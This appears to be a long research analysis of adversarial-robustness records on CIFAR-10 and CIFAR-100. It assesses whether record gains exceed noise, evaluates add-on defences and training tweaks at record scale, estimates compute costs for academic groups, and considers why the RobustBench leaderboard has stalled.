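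Still, the 70.69% is unlikely to be a fluke, since Peng et al. and Bartoldson et al. both beat it with about the same training compute.

### Can a single run be trusted?

Chance affects a record score in at least two ways. Training uses random starting weights, batches and attack starting points, so a second run gives a slightly different model. The test uses only 10,000 photographs, and another 10,000 would give a slightly different score.

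Few published measurements show how much results vary between repeated runs, and none covers a record run, such as a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs. Wang and colleagues found a spread of 0.12 points across five runs, each training a WRN-28-10 on 1 million generated images for 400 epochs. Rebuffi and colleagues found spreads two to three times as large, 0.24 and 0.39 points, over ten runs.

Gowal and colleagues kept the better of two models for every setting and report an average "absolute" difference of −0.12 points between the two. An absolute difference can't be negative, so this is probably an average in which positive and negative differences cancel, which would make it a poor measure of the spread. Keeping the better model also doesn't help much. At around 66% accuracy, a score on the 1,024 held-out images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the choice between two similar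 models is close to random.

The error from the test set is easier to work out. If a model classifies a share p of n test images correctly, and the images are a random sample, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7069 \times 0.2931}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.46 \text{ points.}$$

The 95% interval for the score of Wang and colleagues' model is about 69.8% to 71.6%, which includes the next record of 71.07%. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of photographs, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.64 points, so the 0.38-point gain could easily have arisen by chance.

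But both models faced the same photographs, and this makes the comparison tighter. Some images are easy for both models and some defeat both, and neither kind affects the difference. If the test set happens to contain many difficult pictures, both scores fall together. Only the images on which one model is right and the other wrong matter. Let b be the number that only the new model gets right and c the number that only the old one does. The difference in scores is (b − c)/n, which here means that b is 38 larger than c, and its standard error is roughly

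$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

The answer depends on how often the two models disagree:

| Images on which only one model is right | Standard error of the difference | 0.38 points in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.17 points | 2.2 |
| 5% | 0.22 points | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.32 points | 1.2 |
| 41% (unrelated mistakes) | 0.64 points | 0.6 |

The step between these two models exceeds about two standard errors, the usual threshold for a real difference, only if their results differ on fewer than about 3.8% of the images. The papers do not give that percentage, but anyone with both sets of weights could find it by running AutoAttack on each model and comparing the results image by image.

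A clear result would show that one trained model is better than another, but to show that the network design is better, the gain also has to exceed the variation between training runs. If single runs have a spread of 0.12 points, the difference between two of them has a spread of about 0.17, and the 0.38-point gain looks fairly convincing. With a spread of 0.3 points per run, that figure rises to 0.42 and the gain is very weak evidence. Telling the designs apart would then take about five runs of each, or roughly 26,000 A100-hours for ten WRN-70-16 models.

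The smaller experiments of Peng and colleagues give some support to their design. With 1 million images, the modified networks gained 1.76 points for the WRN-28-10 and 0.79 for the WRN-70-16 over the scores that Wang and colleagues published, which were stronger than Peng and colleagues' own baselines. So the design probably helps, but by less as the network and the training run grow. The size of the gain also depends on the attack. Under 20-step PGD, the largest model led by 1.39 points, more than three times its lead under AutoAttack.

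Other gains between records are much less likely to be noise. The gain from 66.11% to 70.69% is about seven standard errors even without pairing, and the one from 71.07% to 73.71% is more than four. The latest gain, from 73.71% to 74.97%, is about two. Pairing would probably strengthen that result, but it requires both models' weights, and the transformer's are not public.

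## What can a group with a small budget add?

The most promising extension that needs little extra compute is training the classifier to imitate the diffusion model's internal features. This adds about 4% to training time and has raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points in networks trained on generated images, though nobody seems to have tried it on a record-sized network. The best-known add-on, MeanSparse, needs no training, but its gain disappeared under a stronger attack. Other groups have filtered the input, changed the loss, selected images or weakened the training attack, with gains that are mostly small or hard to distinguish from chance.

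### Modifying a released network

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, inserted a simple operation before every activation function of an already trained network:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here a is one feature value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel over the training images, and α sets the width of the band. Any value close to μ becomes exactly μ. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can combine many of them to change the network's prediction.

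Computing μ and σ takes one pass over the training images, which takes about 100 seconds on an A100. Choosing α takes a short search. On Peng and colleagues' modified WRN-70-16, α = 0.25 lowered clean accuracy by 0.03 points and raised accuracy under one of AutoAttack's component attacks from 73.87% to 74.74%. At α = 0.5, both scores were lower than the original network's.

The gains under the full AutoAttack were as large as some of the improvements from one record to the next. RobustBench lists lower scores for two of the networks, based on a stronger attack.

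| Network | Unmodified | With MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Ra WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 71.41% | Not listed |

The operation's output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero, which weakens every attack in AutoAttack except Square Attack. The stronger attack runs the true operation in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass, which gives it a usable gradient. The comparison with the unmodified networks is fair because they don't contain this operation, so the substitution would change nothing for them.

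Amini and colleagues knew that their method masks gradients and tested for it, but only on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network. Their adapted attack penalised changes to the features that the operation would block. It lowered the score from 53.89% to 53.56%, still 2 points above the unmodified network. The paper doesn't describe a replacement for the missing gradients, which may be why the attack had so little effect. They also found a gain under Square Attack, but this is weak evidence because Square Attack alone is much less effective than gradient attacks on an ordinary network.

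A second kind of add-on aims at clean accuracy. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, averaged the predicted probabilities of a robust network and an ordinary one, giving the robust network a weight α of at least one half. They first rounded the ordinary network's output to full confidence in a single class. An attacker who completely controls that network can therefore add at most 1 − α to one wrong class, and the robust network's answer stands whenever its lead over every other class exceeds

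$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Combining a robust network with an ordinary one works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. The ordinary network can then correct many of the robust network's mistakes without giving the attacker much influence. Bai and colleagues widened this difference in confidence with a transformation that has three adjustable numbers. Finding those numbers takes under ten seconds on a laptop, but it first requires an attack on 1,000 images, which took about an hour on one GPU for CIFAR-100.

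On CIFAR-10, the combination classifies 95.19% of clean images correctly. RobustBench lists the combination's robust base as a WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images. The two such networks near the top of the leaderboard reach about 93.3% on clean images, so the combination gains about 1.9 points. Under an attack adapted to the mixture, its robust accuracy is 69.71%, between 1.0 and 1.4 points below those two networks. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from the same line of work, trains a third network to control the mixing. It reaches 95.23% on clean images but only 68.06% under attack, so the version without training offers the better trade-off. Both methods must run a second large network, a ResNet-152, for every image they classify.

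### Adding noise and filters to the input

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, defended a network by processing images before they reached it. They added random noise to each image, then repeatedly applied a bilateral filter, which smooths an image without blurring its edges by averaging each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. They argue that the two steps address different weaknesses, with the noise moving an attacked image out of a narrow region of errors and the filter moving it back towards natural images.

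Even 100 passes of the filter take less than 0.1% of the FLOPs of one forward pass through a WRN-82-12. But the network has to train with the noise and filters in place, so this method cannot use released weights as they are. Stalder and colleagues trained a WRN-82-12 for 3,000 epochs on eight Quadro RTX 6000 workstation GPUs, which took about 20 days, or 3,840 GPU-hours. They put the training compute at about 35% of the WRN-94-16's. The FLOP rule gives 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is only 15% of the WRN-94-16's compute and about the same as Wang and colleagues used for their 2023 record.

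The network scored 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, above the WRN-94-16. But standard AutoAttack is a poor test of a random defence, because each gradient reflects one draw of the noise and the next draw differs. Under a version that averages gradients over several draws, the score fell to 73.00%. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 71.41% with the same design without noise and filters, so 1.6 points of the gain remained, while clean accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

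Even 73.00% may be too high. In a related attack, Stalder and colleagues averaged only two draws per step, and they suspect that masked gradients explain part of the improvement against larger perturbations. But their baselines also fell short of published scores for reasons they could not find, and they had no compute for repeat runs. Their plain WRN-28-10 reached 64.40% after 2,400 epochs, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues. If the same problem affected the WRN-82-12, the method might do better in the original code.

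*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* illustrates why RobustBench excludes random defences. Another group had trained a small classifier on a frozen diffusion model's features, which takes far less compute than adversarial training, and reported 46.0% under AutoAttack. The score fell to 17.3% when the attack averaged over the random noise.

### Changing the loss

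A new loss function takes almost no compute to run, because it uses only the network's final outputs. In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) proved that the Kullback–Leibler term TRADES uses to compare predictions for the clean and the attacked image is equivalent to a sum of two simpler parts, a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels.

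Splitting the term makes it possible to change each part separately. In the original form, the squared-error part can stop contributing to training in some settings because the loss treats its two inputs differently. The first change removes that asymmetry so this part always has an effect. The second adds information averaged over each class, which makes the loss depend less on the peculiarities of single images. A follow-up, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, keeps both ideas and adds a smoother weighting.

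With a WRN-28-10 and 20 million generated images, the decoupled loss reached 67.73% robust accuracy, compared with 67.31% for the original recipe, while clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. If single runs vary by the 0.12 points that Wang and colleagues measured, the 0.42-point gain is about two and a half times the typical difference between two runs. If they vary by the larger amounts that Rebuffi and colleagues found, the gain could easily be chance. The two later record runs, by Bartoldson and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, both used TRADES, so they provide no evidence about the decoupled loss at their scale.

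### Choosing the images

Nieth and colleagues asked whether the network learns more from some generated images than from others. Their score, called dynamic uncertainty, measures how much the network's confidence in the correct class fluctuates during training. They take the standard deviation of that confidence over a sliding window of ten epochs and average it over the whole run. An image scores high if the network keeps switching between classifying its attacked version correctly and incorrectly, and low if the network learns it early and keeps classifying it correctly.

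Calculating the score directly for every image would require training on all of them, which the score is meant to avoid. Nieth and colleagues therefore calculated it only for the real images and 100,000 generated ones. To estimate the score of each remaining generated image, they used a separate vision network to find the most similar images with known scores, then averaged those scores.

They used the extrapolated scores to keep 1 million images out of 2 million and trained a WRN-28-10 on them.

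| Selection | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.13% | 90.86% |
| By score | 62.29% | 91.22% |
| By score, keeping the classes balanced | 63.56% | 90.50% |

The best selection scored 0.43 points higher than random choice, and the one that ignored class balance scored 0.84 points lower. These are single runs, and the 0.43-point gain is about the same size as the gain from the decoupled loss. Experiments on the real photographs are another reason for caution. When Nieth and colleagues discarded a quarter of the photographs, selecting by score was much better than random selection (52.58% against 47.58%), but when they discarded half, it was worse (41.04% against 44.93%).

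A smaller pool does not shorten training, so discarding a million images saves only their storage and about 9 A100-hours of generation. A group that already has 2 million images could use all of them, since larger pools have raised accuracy more than selection by score has.

### Using the diffusion model's features

A diffusion model has to recognise what is in a noisy picture in order to clean it up, so its internal activations contain useful information about the image. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses them as a second target for the classifier. At each training step, the frozen EDM model receives the clean image with a little noise added, and the program records the activations in the middle of its network. A small extra network translates the classifier's features for the attacked image into the same form. The loss then rewards similarity between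 the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda \cdot \cos\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}(x')),\; h_{\text{diffusion}}(x_t)\big)$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, x_t is the noisy image, g is the extra network, and λ = 1.2 is the weight of the new term. The diffusion model and the extra network are not needed after training, so classifying an image takes the same compute as before.

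The method adds only part of a pass through the diffusion model to a step that already takes 27 classifier passes, so training time rises by about 4%. Memory use rises by about a gigabyte per GPU. The method uses the public EDM model that produced the training images, so a group doesn't have to train anything new beforehand.

The scores with alignment are averages of three runs, with the spread between them.

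| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% ± 0.20 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% ± 0.04 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% ± 0.03 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% ± 0.06 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03% ± 0.18 |

Clean accuracy also rose in every row, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Gains in every row are better evidence than a single run, though not all the baselines came from the same code. The WRN-28-10 scores without alignment are the ones Wang and colleagues published.

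Alignment added 4% to training time and improved both models' scores about as much as doubling their training would. With 1 million images, the aligned WRN-28-10 scored slightly higher after 400 epochs than the 63.96% that the original recipe reached after 800. ViT-B/2 went from 71.31% to 72.52% when Wu and colleagues tripled its training to 6,000 epochs. With alignment it reached 72.03%, which would otherwise take an estimated 1.9 times the training, based on interpolation between those two scores.

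The benefit of alignment depends on which model supplies the target features. When the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a classifier of the same design, trained on equally noisy images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the score without alignment. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, gave only 63.60%. On ImageNet, features from three popular self-supervised networks made training collapse within a few epochs, while diffusion features improved both networks tested.

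Most of this work ran on machines with four H100s, the Nvidia GPU generation after the A100, and each epoch took about two minutes. At that pace, a 2,400-epoch run would take roughly 320 H100-hours. The researchers estimate that the whole project used about 6,000 GPU-hours. The largest CIFAR-10 network in these tests was ViT-B/2, with 85 million parameters.

### Single-step training

The most direct way to save compute is to attack each training image once instead of ten times. With the TRADES loss, that cuts a training step from 27 forward passes to 9. Wang and colleagues' record run would have taken about 880 A100-hours instead of 2,648 if its running time had fallen in proportion.

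Around 2020, several groups developed single-step training, which could produce a moderately robust CIFAR-10 classifier in minutes. RobustBench lists two models trained this way, both small PreActResNet-18 networks, with robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93%. Gowal and colleagues later reached 58.63% with the same kind of network, using ten-step attacks and 100 million generated images.

The main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to defeat one particular attack. According to *SORA* (2026), robustness against multi-step attacks can drop to zero within a few epochs while robustness against the single-step attack rises rapidly. Clean accuracy stays high during the collapse, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), so a team that monitors only clean accuracy could miss it.

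Newer methods mostly avoid the collapse by adding noise, adjusting the step size or penalising abrupt changes in the network's output. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack for one such method, which uses 1.42 times as much compute as plain single-step training. The best competing single-step method scored 50.10%. When the researchers restored the plain single step to their recipe, one of three runs still collapsed.

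No published work seems to combine single-step training with millions of generated images. Training the WRN-28-10 this way for 400 epochs should take around 30 A100-hours, a third of the usual time. Generated images may not prevent the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step training. They largely prevented robust overfitting, but that is a slow decline with a different cause. Starting from a trained network might help, since *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found single-step training surprisingly stable for fine-tuning pretrained models.

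### Do the gains carry over to record scale?

Published results on networks of roughly record size exist for only two of the methods that aim to raise robust accuracy. One, MeanSparse, failed at that size. The other, noise and filtering, kept a gain of 1.6 points under the attack that accounts for randomness, but no outside group has reported attacking that network. MixedNUTS also works with a WRN-70-16, where it trades some robustness for clean accuracy.

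For the other methods, the best available clue is how the gain changes with longer training or more data. The table uses the original recipes' published scores as baselines where they exist.

| Method | Weaker setting | Gain | Stronger setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled loss | WRN-34-10, no generated images | 1.9 | WRN-28-10, 20 million images | 0.4 |
| Diffusion features | WRN-34-10, no generated images | 2.4 | WRN-28-10, 20 million images | 0.6 |
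| Diffusion features | ViT-B/2, 500 epochs | 1.3 | ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs | 0.7 |
| Noise and filters, attack averaged over draws | WRN-28-10, 1 million images | 3.9 | WRN-82-12, 50 million images | 1.6 |

Every gain shrinks by almost half or more. The gain from the network design of Peng and colleagues shrank similarly, and CutMix, which had helped the first record, lowered the score once the images came from EDM. Some of these improvements probably compensate for too little data or training, so they help less in a record run. A small-scale gain of half a point is therefore weak evidence of any gain at record scale.

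Diffusion features have the best chance of helping, because they still added 0.7 points to a network that already scored above 71%. If the overhead stayed at 4%, testing them on Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 would add only about 220 chip-hours to the original run, but the group would still have to pay for that run's 5,460 chip-hours.

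## Which groups hold the records, and does compute explain it?

Most groups lacked the compute to set a record, but compute does not explain well which of the others did. Each of the six records since 2021 involved a company, a national laboratory or hardware lent by Google. Yet a well-equipped university group could have done the 2023 run on its own GPUs, and no company that trains the largest AI models has set a record since 2021. New leaderboard entries have also become scarce at every level of compute, including levels available to a small group, so rising compute requirements are at most part of the reason for the slowdown.

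### The leaderboard since 2024

As of April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, and the WRN-94-16 from 2024 was still first with 73.71%. The top five models were all trained on 50 million or more generated images, and the top ten on at least 20 million. The best model trained without generated images or outside photographs, a WRN-34-20 from 2024, ranked 38th with 58.09%.

Progress without additional images has nearly stopped. The best model trained without them scored 57.20% in October 2020, and the best score in that category rose by only 0.89 points over about the next four years. Generated images raised the top score by 16.5 points over the same period.

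New entries have dried up too. The table counts the CIFAR-10 entries by the publication year the board gives for each.

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1 | 18 | 25 | 23 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

In *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, Bunzel (2026) also found 98 CIFAR-10 models on the board, none dated after 2024, so the board had probably not changed since April. Bunzel names the MeanSparse network as the most robust, but only because the comparison ranks models by standard AutoAttack.

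The top CIFAR-100 entry is even older. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench was the WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023, with 42.66% robust accuracy. The second entry was the same network with MeanSparse added.

Wu and colleagues have published higher scores on both datasets, 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, but neither leaderboard lists them. The CIFAR-100 model trained for 6,000 epochs, or about 3,300 chip-hours at their published speed. Their smaller ViT-B/2 also narrowly beat the listed CIFAR-100 leader, scoring 42.74% after only about 340 chip-hours. The models are probably missing from the leaderboards because RobustBench's organisers need a model's weights to test it, and the weights for these models are not public.

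### Who set each record, and on whose hardware

| Record | Institutions | Training hardware | Support the researchers acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 64.25% | DeepMind | Not stated, probably TPU v3 | None found |
| Gowal and colleagues, 66.11% | DeepMind | TPU v3 | None found |
| Wang and colleagues, 70.69% | Wuhan University, Sea AI Lab | 8 A100s, owner not stated | Chinese state research grants |
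| Peng and colleagues, 71.07% | Georgia Tech, Intel | Not stated | US defence research agency DARPA, gifts from nine companies |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 73.71% | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Not stated | US Department of Energy, the laboratory's own research fund |
| Wu and colleagues, 74.97% | Jinan University | 128 TPU v4 chips | Google's TPU Research Cloud, Chinese state research grants |

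Only the two DeepMind records came entirely from a company. Wang and colleagues included both university and company researchers. The first author, Zekai Wang, was at Wuhan University and did the work as an intern at Sea AI Lab, the research arm of the Singapore internet company Sea. Four of the six authors worked at the lab. Wang and colleagues do not say who owned the eight A100s, but Sea is the more likely owner because Wang did the work as an intern there.

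Peng and colleagues' paper has six authors at Georgia Tech and three at Intel. They received gifts from companies including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which all sell or rent AI hardware, but they do not say whether any of the gifts were computing time. They trained with 50 million generated images only on CIFAR-10, because of limited computing resources. On CIFAR-100 they stopped at 1 million images and reached 38.73%, about 4 points below the leader. This is direct evidence that limited compute has helped keep the 2023 CIFAR-100 model in first place.

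The Livermore team, by contrast, worked entirely within a US government laboratory. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge a Department of Energy contract and a project grant from the laboratory's internal research programme. They presumably used the laboratory's own cluster, though the paper does not say so.

The Jinan record is the hardest to explain by dividing institutions into rich and poor. All six authors were at a university in Guangzhou, and they thank Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free access to TPUs, for their computing. The team set the highest published score, but on a 128-chip machine that very few universities could have provided.

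### What academic groups have

The best-known survey of academic computing, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), covered only 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. These figures are a rough guide, because the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students.

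The next table shows how long several of the runs would take on such hardware. It leaves out image generation, since a group can download 50 million images for free. The times for the two transformers are calculated on the assumption that an A100 works as fast as a TPU v4 chip did for Wu and colleagues.

| Run | Robust accuracy | A100-hours | On 4 A100s | On 16 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs | 71.31% | 340 | 3.5 days | 21 hours |
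| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 67.31% | 552 | 6 days | 1.4 days |
| WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 70.69% | 2,648 | 28 days | 7 days |
| ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | 74.97% | 5,460 | 57 days | 14 days |
| WRN-94-16, 10,000 epochs | 73.71% | 18,000 | 188 days | 47 days |

The typical survey respondent could train the WRN-28-10, and the better-equipped respondents could repeat the 2023 record run. Nearly none of them could train the WRN-94-16, at least at the speed that Wang and colleagues measured.

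The first row is surprising because it beats the 2023 records of both Wang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues with half a week on four GPUs. This depends heavily on the assumption that each A100 averages about 100 teraflops, a third of the chip's 16-bit peak. The program of Wang and colleagues ran at 22 teraflops. Some of that gap is probably avoidable. When Khandelwal and colleagues searched for the best software settings for a family of language models, training ran 4.3 times faster on average than with the default settings. Their methods included compiling the model, using hand-written GPU routines and recomputing intermediate values to save memory. But nobody seems to have published a similar test for adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues were probably already using one of the speed-ups, the TF32 number format.

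GPU counts also overstate what people can do with them. In the survey, 41% said their cluster could not spread a job over several machines, which usually rules out a 16-GPU run. One respondent reported waiting two to three days for GPUs, and others said waits were longer near conference deadlines. Access varies widely between institutions. A professor at a US liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs in one computer, while a Swiss respondent expected a national system with 10,000 H100s.

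At $2 per A100-hour, the 2023 record run costs about $6,200 including the images, a third of the $19,000 that Khandelwal and colleagues give as the price of one A100. The $2 rate is realistic, since they put the cost of reserving an eight-A100 machine from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. Buying the machine costs less than $200,000, or under $0.60 per GPU-hour over five years of constant use, before electricity and staff. But 85% of respondents had no cloud budget. A group without one can't rent GPUs for even a $6,200 run, so whether it can do the work depends on what its university has already bought.

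Newer evidence is broadly similar. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) counted the GPUs reported in papers on natural language processing. The median reported capacity rose from 91 teraflops in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, which is the 16-bit peak of four A100s. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a count used nine or more GPUs. These figures do not measure what a university robustness group has, because the papers are from another field, some came from companies, and about half of the 2025 papers gave no count. Still, four A100s is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary project.

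A comparable survey of robustness researchers does not seem to exist. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, published in November 2026, still relies on figures from a 2024 survey. It also describes a possible way around the problem in the United States, where the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre to operate a permanent national AI research resource. The organisers are still working out how it will operate, and it is not clear that researchers at poorer institutions will get to use it.

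### Does cost select the record holders?

The leaderboard adds to the evidence from the table of institutions that compute helps explain the records. Every listed score above 68% appears to come from a network that used at least about as much training compute as the 2023 record, or from an add-on to such a network. The best entry below 68% is a WRN-28-10 that scored 67.73% with about a sixth of the compute. A good new loss function could not lift a small network above 68%.

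Searching for a recipe is a bigger barrier than the final run. Wang and colleagues' trial runs on the WRN-28-10 would take 86 days on four A100s, and the record model would take another 28. A group can skip most of the trial runs by copying a published recipe, but that only reproduces an existing score. Finding a change that improves the score takes more trial runs. This search, which published run times leave out, is probably the biggest disadvantage for an ordinary academic group.

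Several facts count against cost as the whole explanation:

- Three of the six records have first authors from universities, at Wuhan, Georgia Tech and Jinan. All three had help from a company, so they show that academics can get hold of the compute, not that they don't need it.
- The Livermore team's WRN-82-8 beat the 2023 record with about the same training compute. Another group with the same hardware could have done this, if it had known the right split between model size and images. The team found it through a grid of experiments that took more than 30 times as much compute, though, so this example cuts both ways.
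- Eight workstation GPUs were enough for Stalder and colleagues to complete a run about as large as the 2023 record.

The strongest evidence against compute as the explanation is that the largest AI companies, which have plenty of it, are not at the top. DeepMind has 12 entries on the CIFAR-10 board from its papers of 2020 and 2021, but has set none of the records since. By the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, one more point would take an estimated 2.5 times the training compute of the latest record, if transformers keep following the curve for Wide ResNets. At Wu and colleagues' training speed, that is about 14,000 chip-hours, or less than $30,000 at $2 an hour. A large AI company could easily afford that, so such companies have evidently had other priorities.

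Studies of other fields do not settle whether compute explains the records. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects with more GPU power were more likely to reach top venues. The 2026 study of language papers concluded more cautiously that more compute does not ensure more impact. Both describe correlations, and strong groups may attract both GPUs and acceptances. There is even less evidence for adversarial training, with six records from five teams. Failed attempts on a record mostly go unpublished, so nobody knows how many groups tried and ran out of compute.

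Compute explains which groups could compete for the records better than it explains which of them won. A group needs perhaps a few thousand A100-hours, or an unusually efficient program, to compete. Among the groups that could, the records went to those that had a better generator, architecture or allocation of compute and cared enough about CIFAR-10 to use it there.

### Why has the leaderboard stalled?

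The compute needed for a record is a poor explanation for when new RobustBench entries declined. They fell from 17 in 2022 to 4 in 2023, before the WRN-94-16 raised the training compute of a record about sevenfold. Entries that needed little compute also declined. RobustBench accepts models far below the top, and three of its ten entries from 2024 used no additional images and scored between 57% and 58%. Compute may still have discouraged submissions indirectly, since a new loss function tested on a WRN-34-10 now ranks around 50th, which does little to promote it.

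Researchers may also have little reason to submit. Wu and colleagues published their record at AAAI, a major conference, without appearing on the board. They cared enough about the ranking to extend their largest run to 10,000 epochs after the Livermore model took first place, and the longer run passed it. Once the result was in print, a listing would have added little for them, though it would have been useful to everyone else. This is only one case, but it means the board's top score is below the published record.

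Doubts about the benchmark are another possible reason. Some of the test images are invalid, as the Livermore team found. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that large generated datasets contain images much more similar to the test photographs than the real training images are, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most. Training on only the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set could give robustness comparable to training on all of them. They argue that current scores may be inflated.

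That conclusion goes further than the finding supports. The EDM model behind most of these images was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so it had no test photographs to copy. A good generator should produce pictures that resemble unseen photographs of the same kind, and if that is all that happened, the classifiers would do equally well on a new test set from the same source. The 1% result doesn't offer a training shortcut either, because choosing those images requires access to the test set. Testing the classifiers with AutoAttack on new photographs collected in the same way would show whether the scores are inflated. Until someone runs that test, the finding justifies caution about how far the robustness extends beyond CIFAR-10, but it gives little reason to dismiss the records.

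Practical value may matter more than either doubt. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries averaged 93.65% accuracy on clean images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. A company choosing one of them would give up a lot of accuracy on ordinary images for protection against an attack it may never face. Wu and colleagues' transformer, which is not on the leaderboard, narrows the gap to 3.7 points, smaller than the gap for any listed model.

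The explanation with the most direct support is that researchers moved to larger problems. Juntao Wu and Ke Wang, listed first and last on the Jinan record paper, published their next paper on ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-sized photographs. That paper, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) had already applied adversarial training to DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection, and raised the ImageNet record for the l-infinity norm by 11.4 points. Gains of that size are no longer available on CIFAR-10, where the last record added 1.26 points.

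Language models have probably drawn researchers away as well. Bartoldson and colleagues presented CIFAR-10 as a test case for whether anyone can make much larger models robust, and other researchers have since run scaling studies of adversarial training on language models. It is harder to show that this shift caused the stall, because nobody has tracked what the researchers behind earlier leaderboard entries worked on next. But it would explain why submissions fell at every level of compute at once, which the amount of compute needed for a record run cannot explain.
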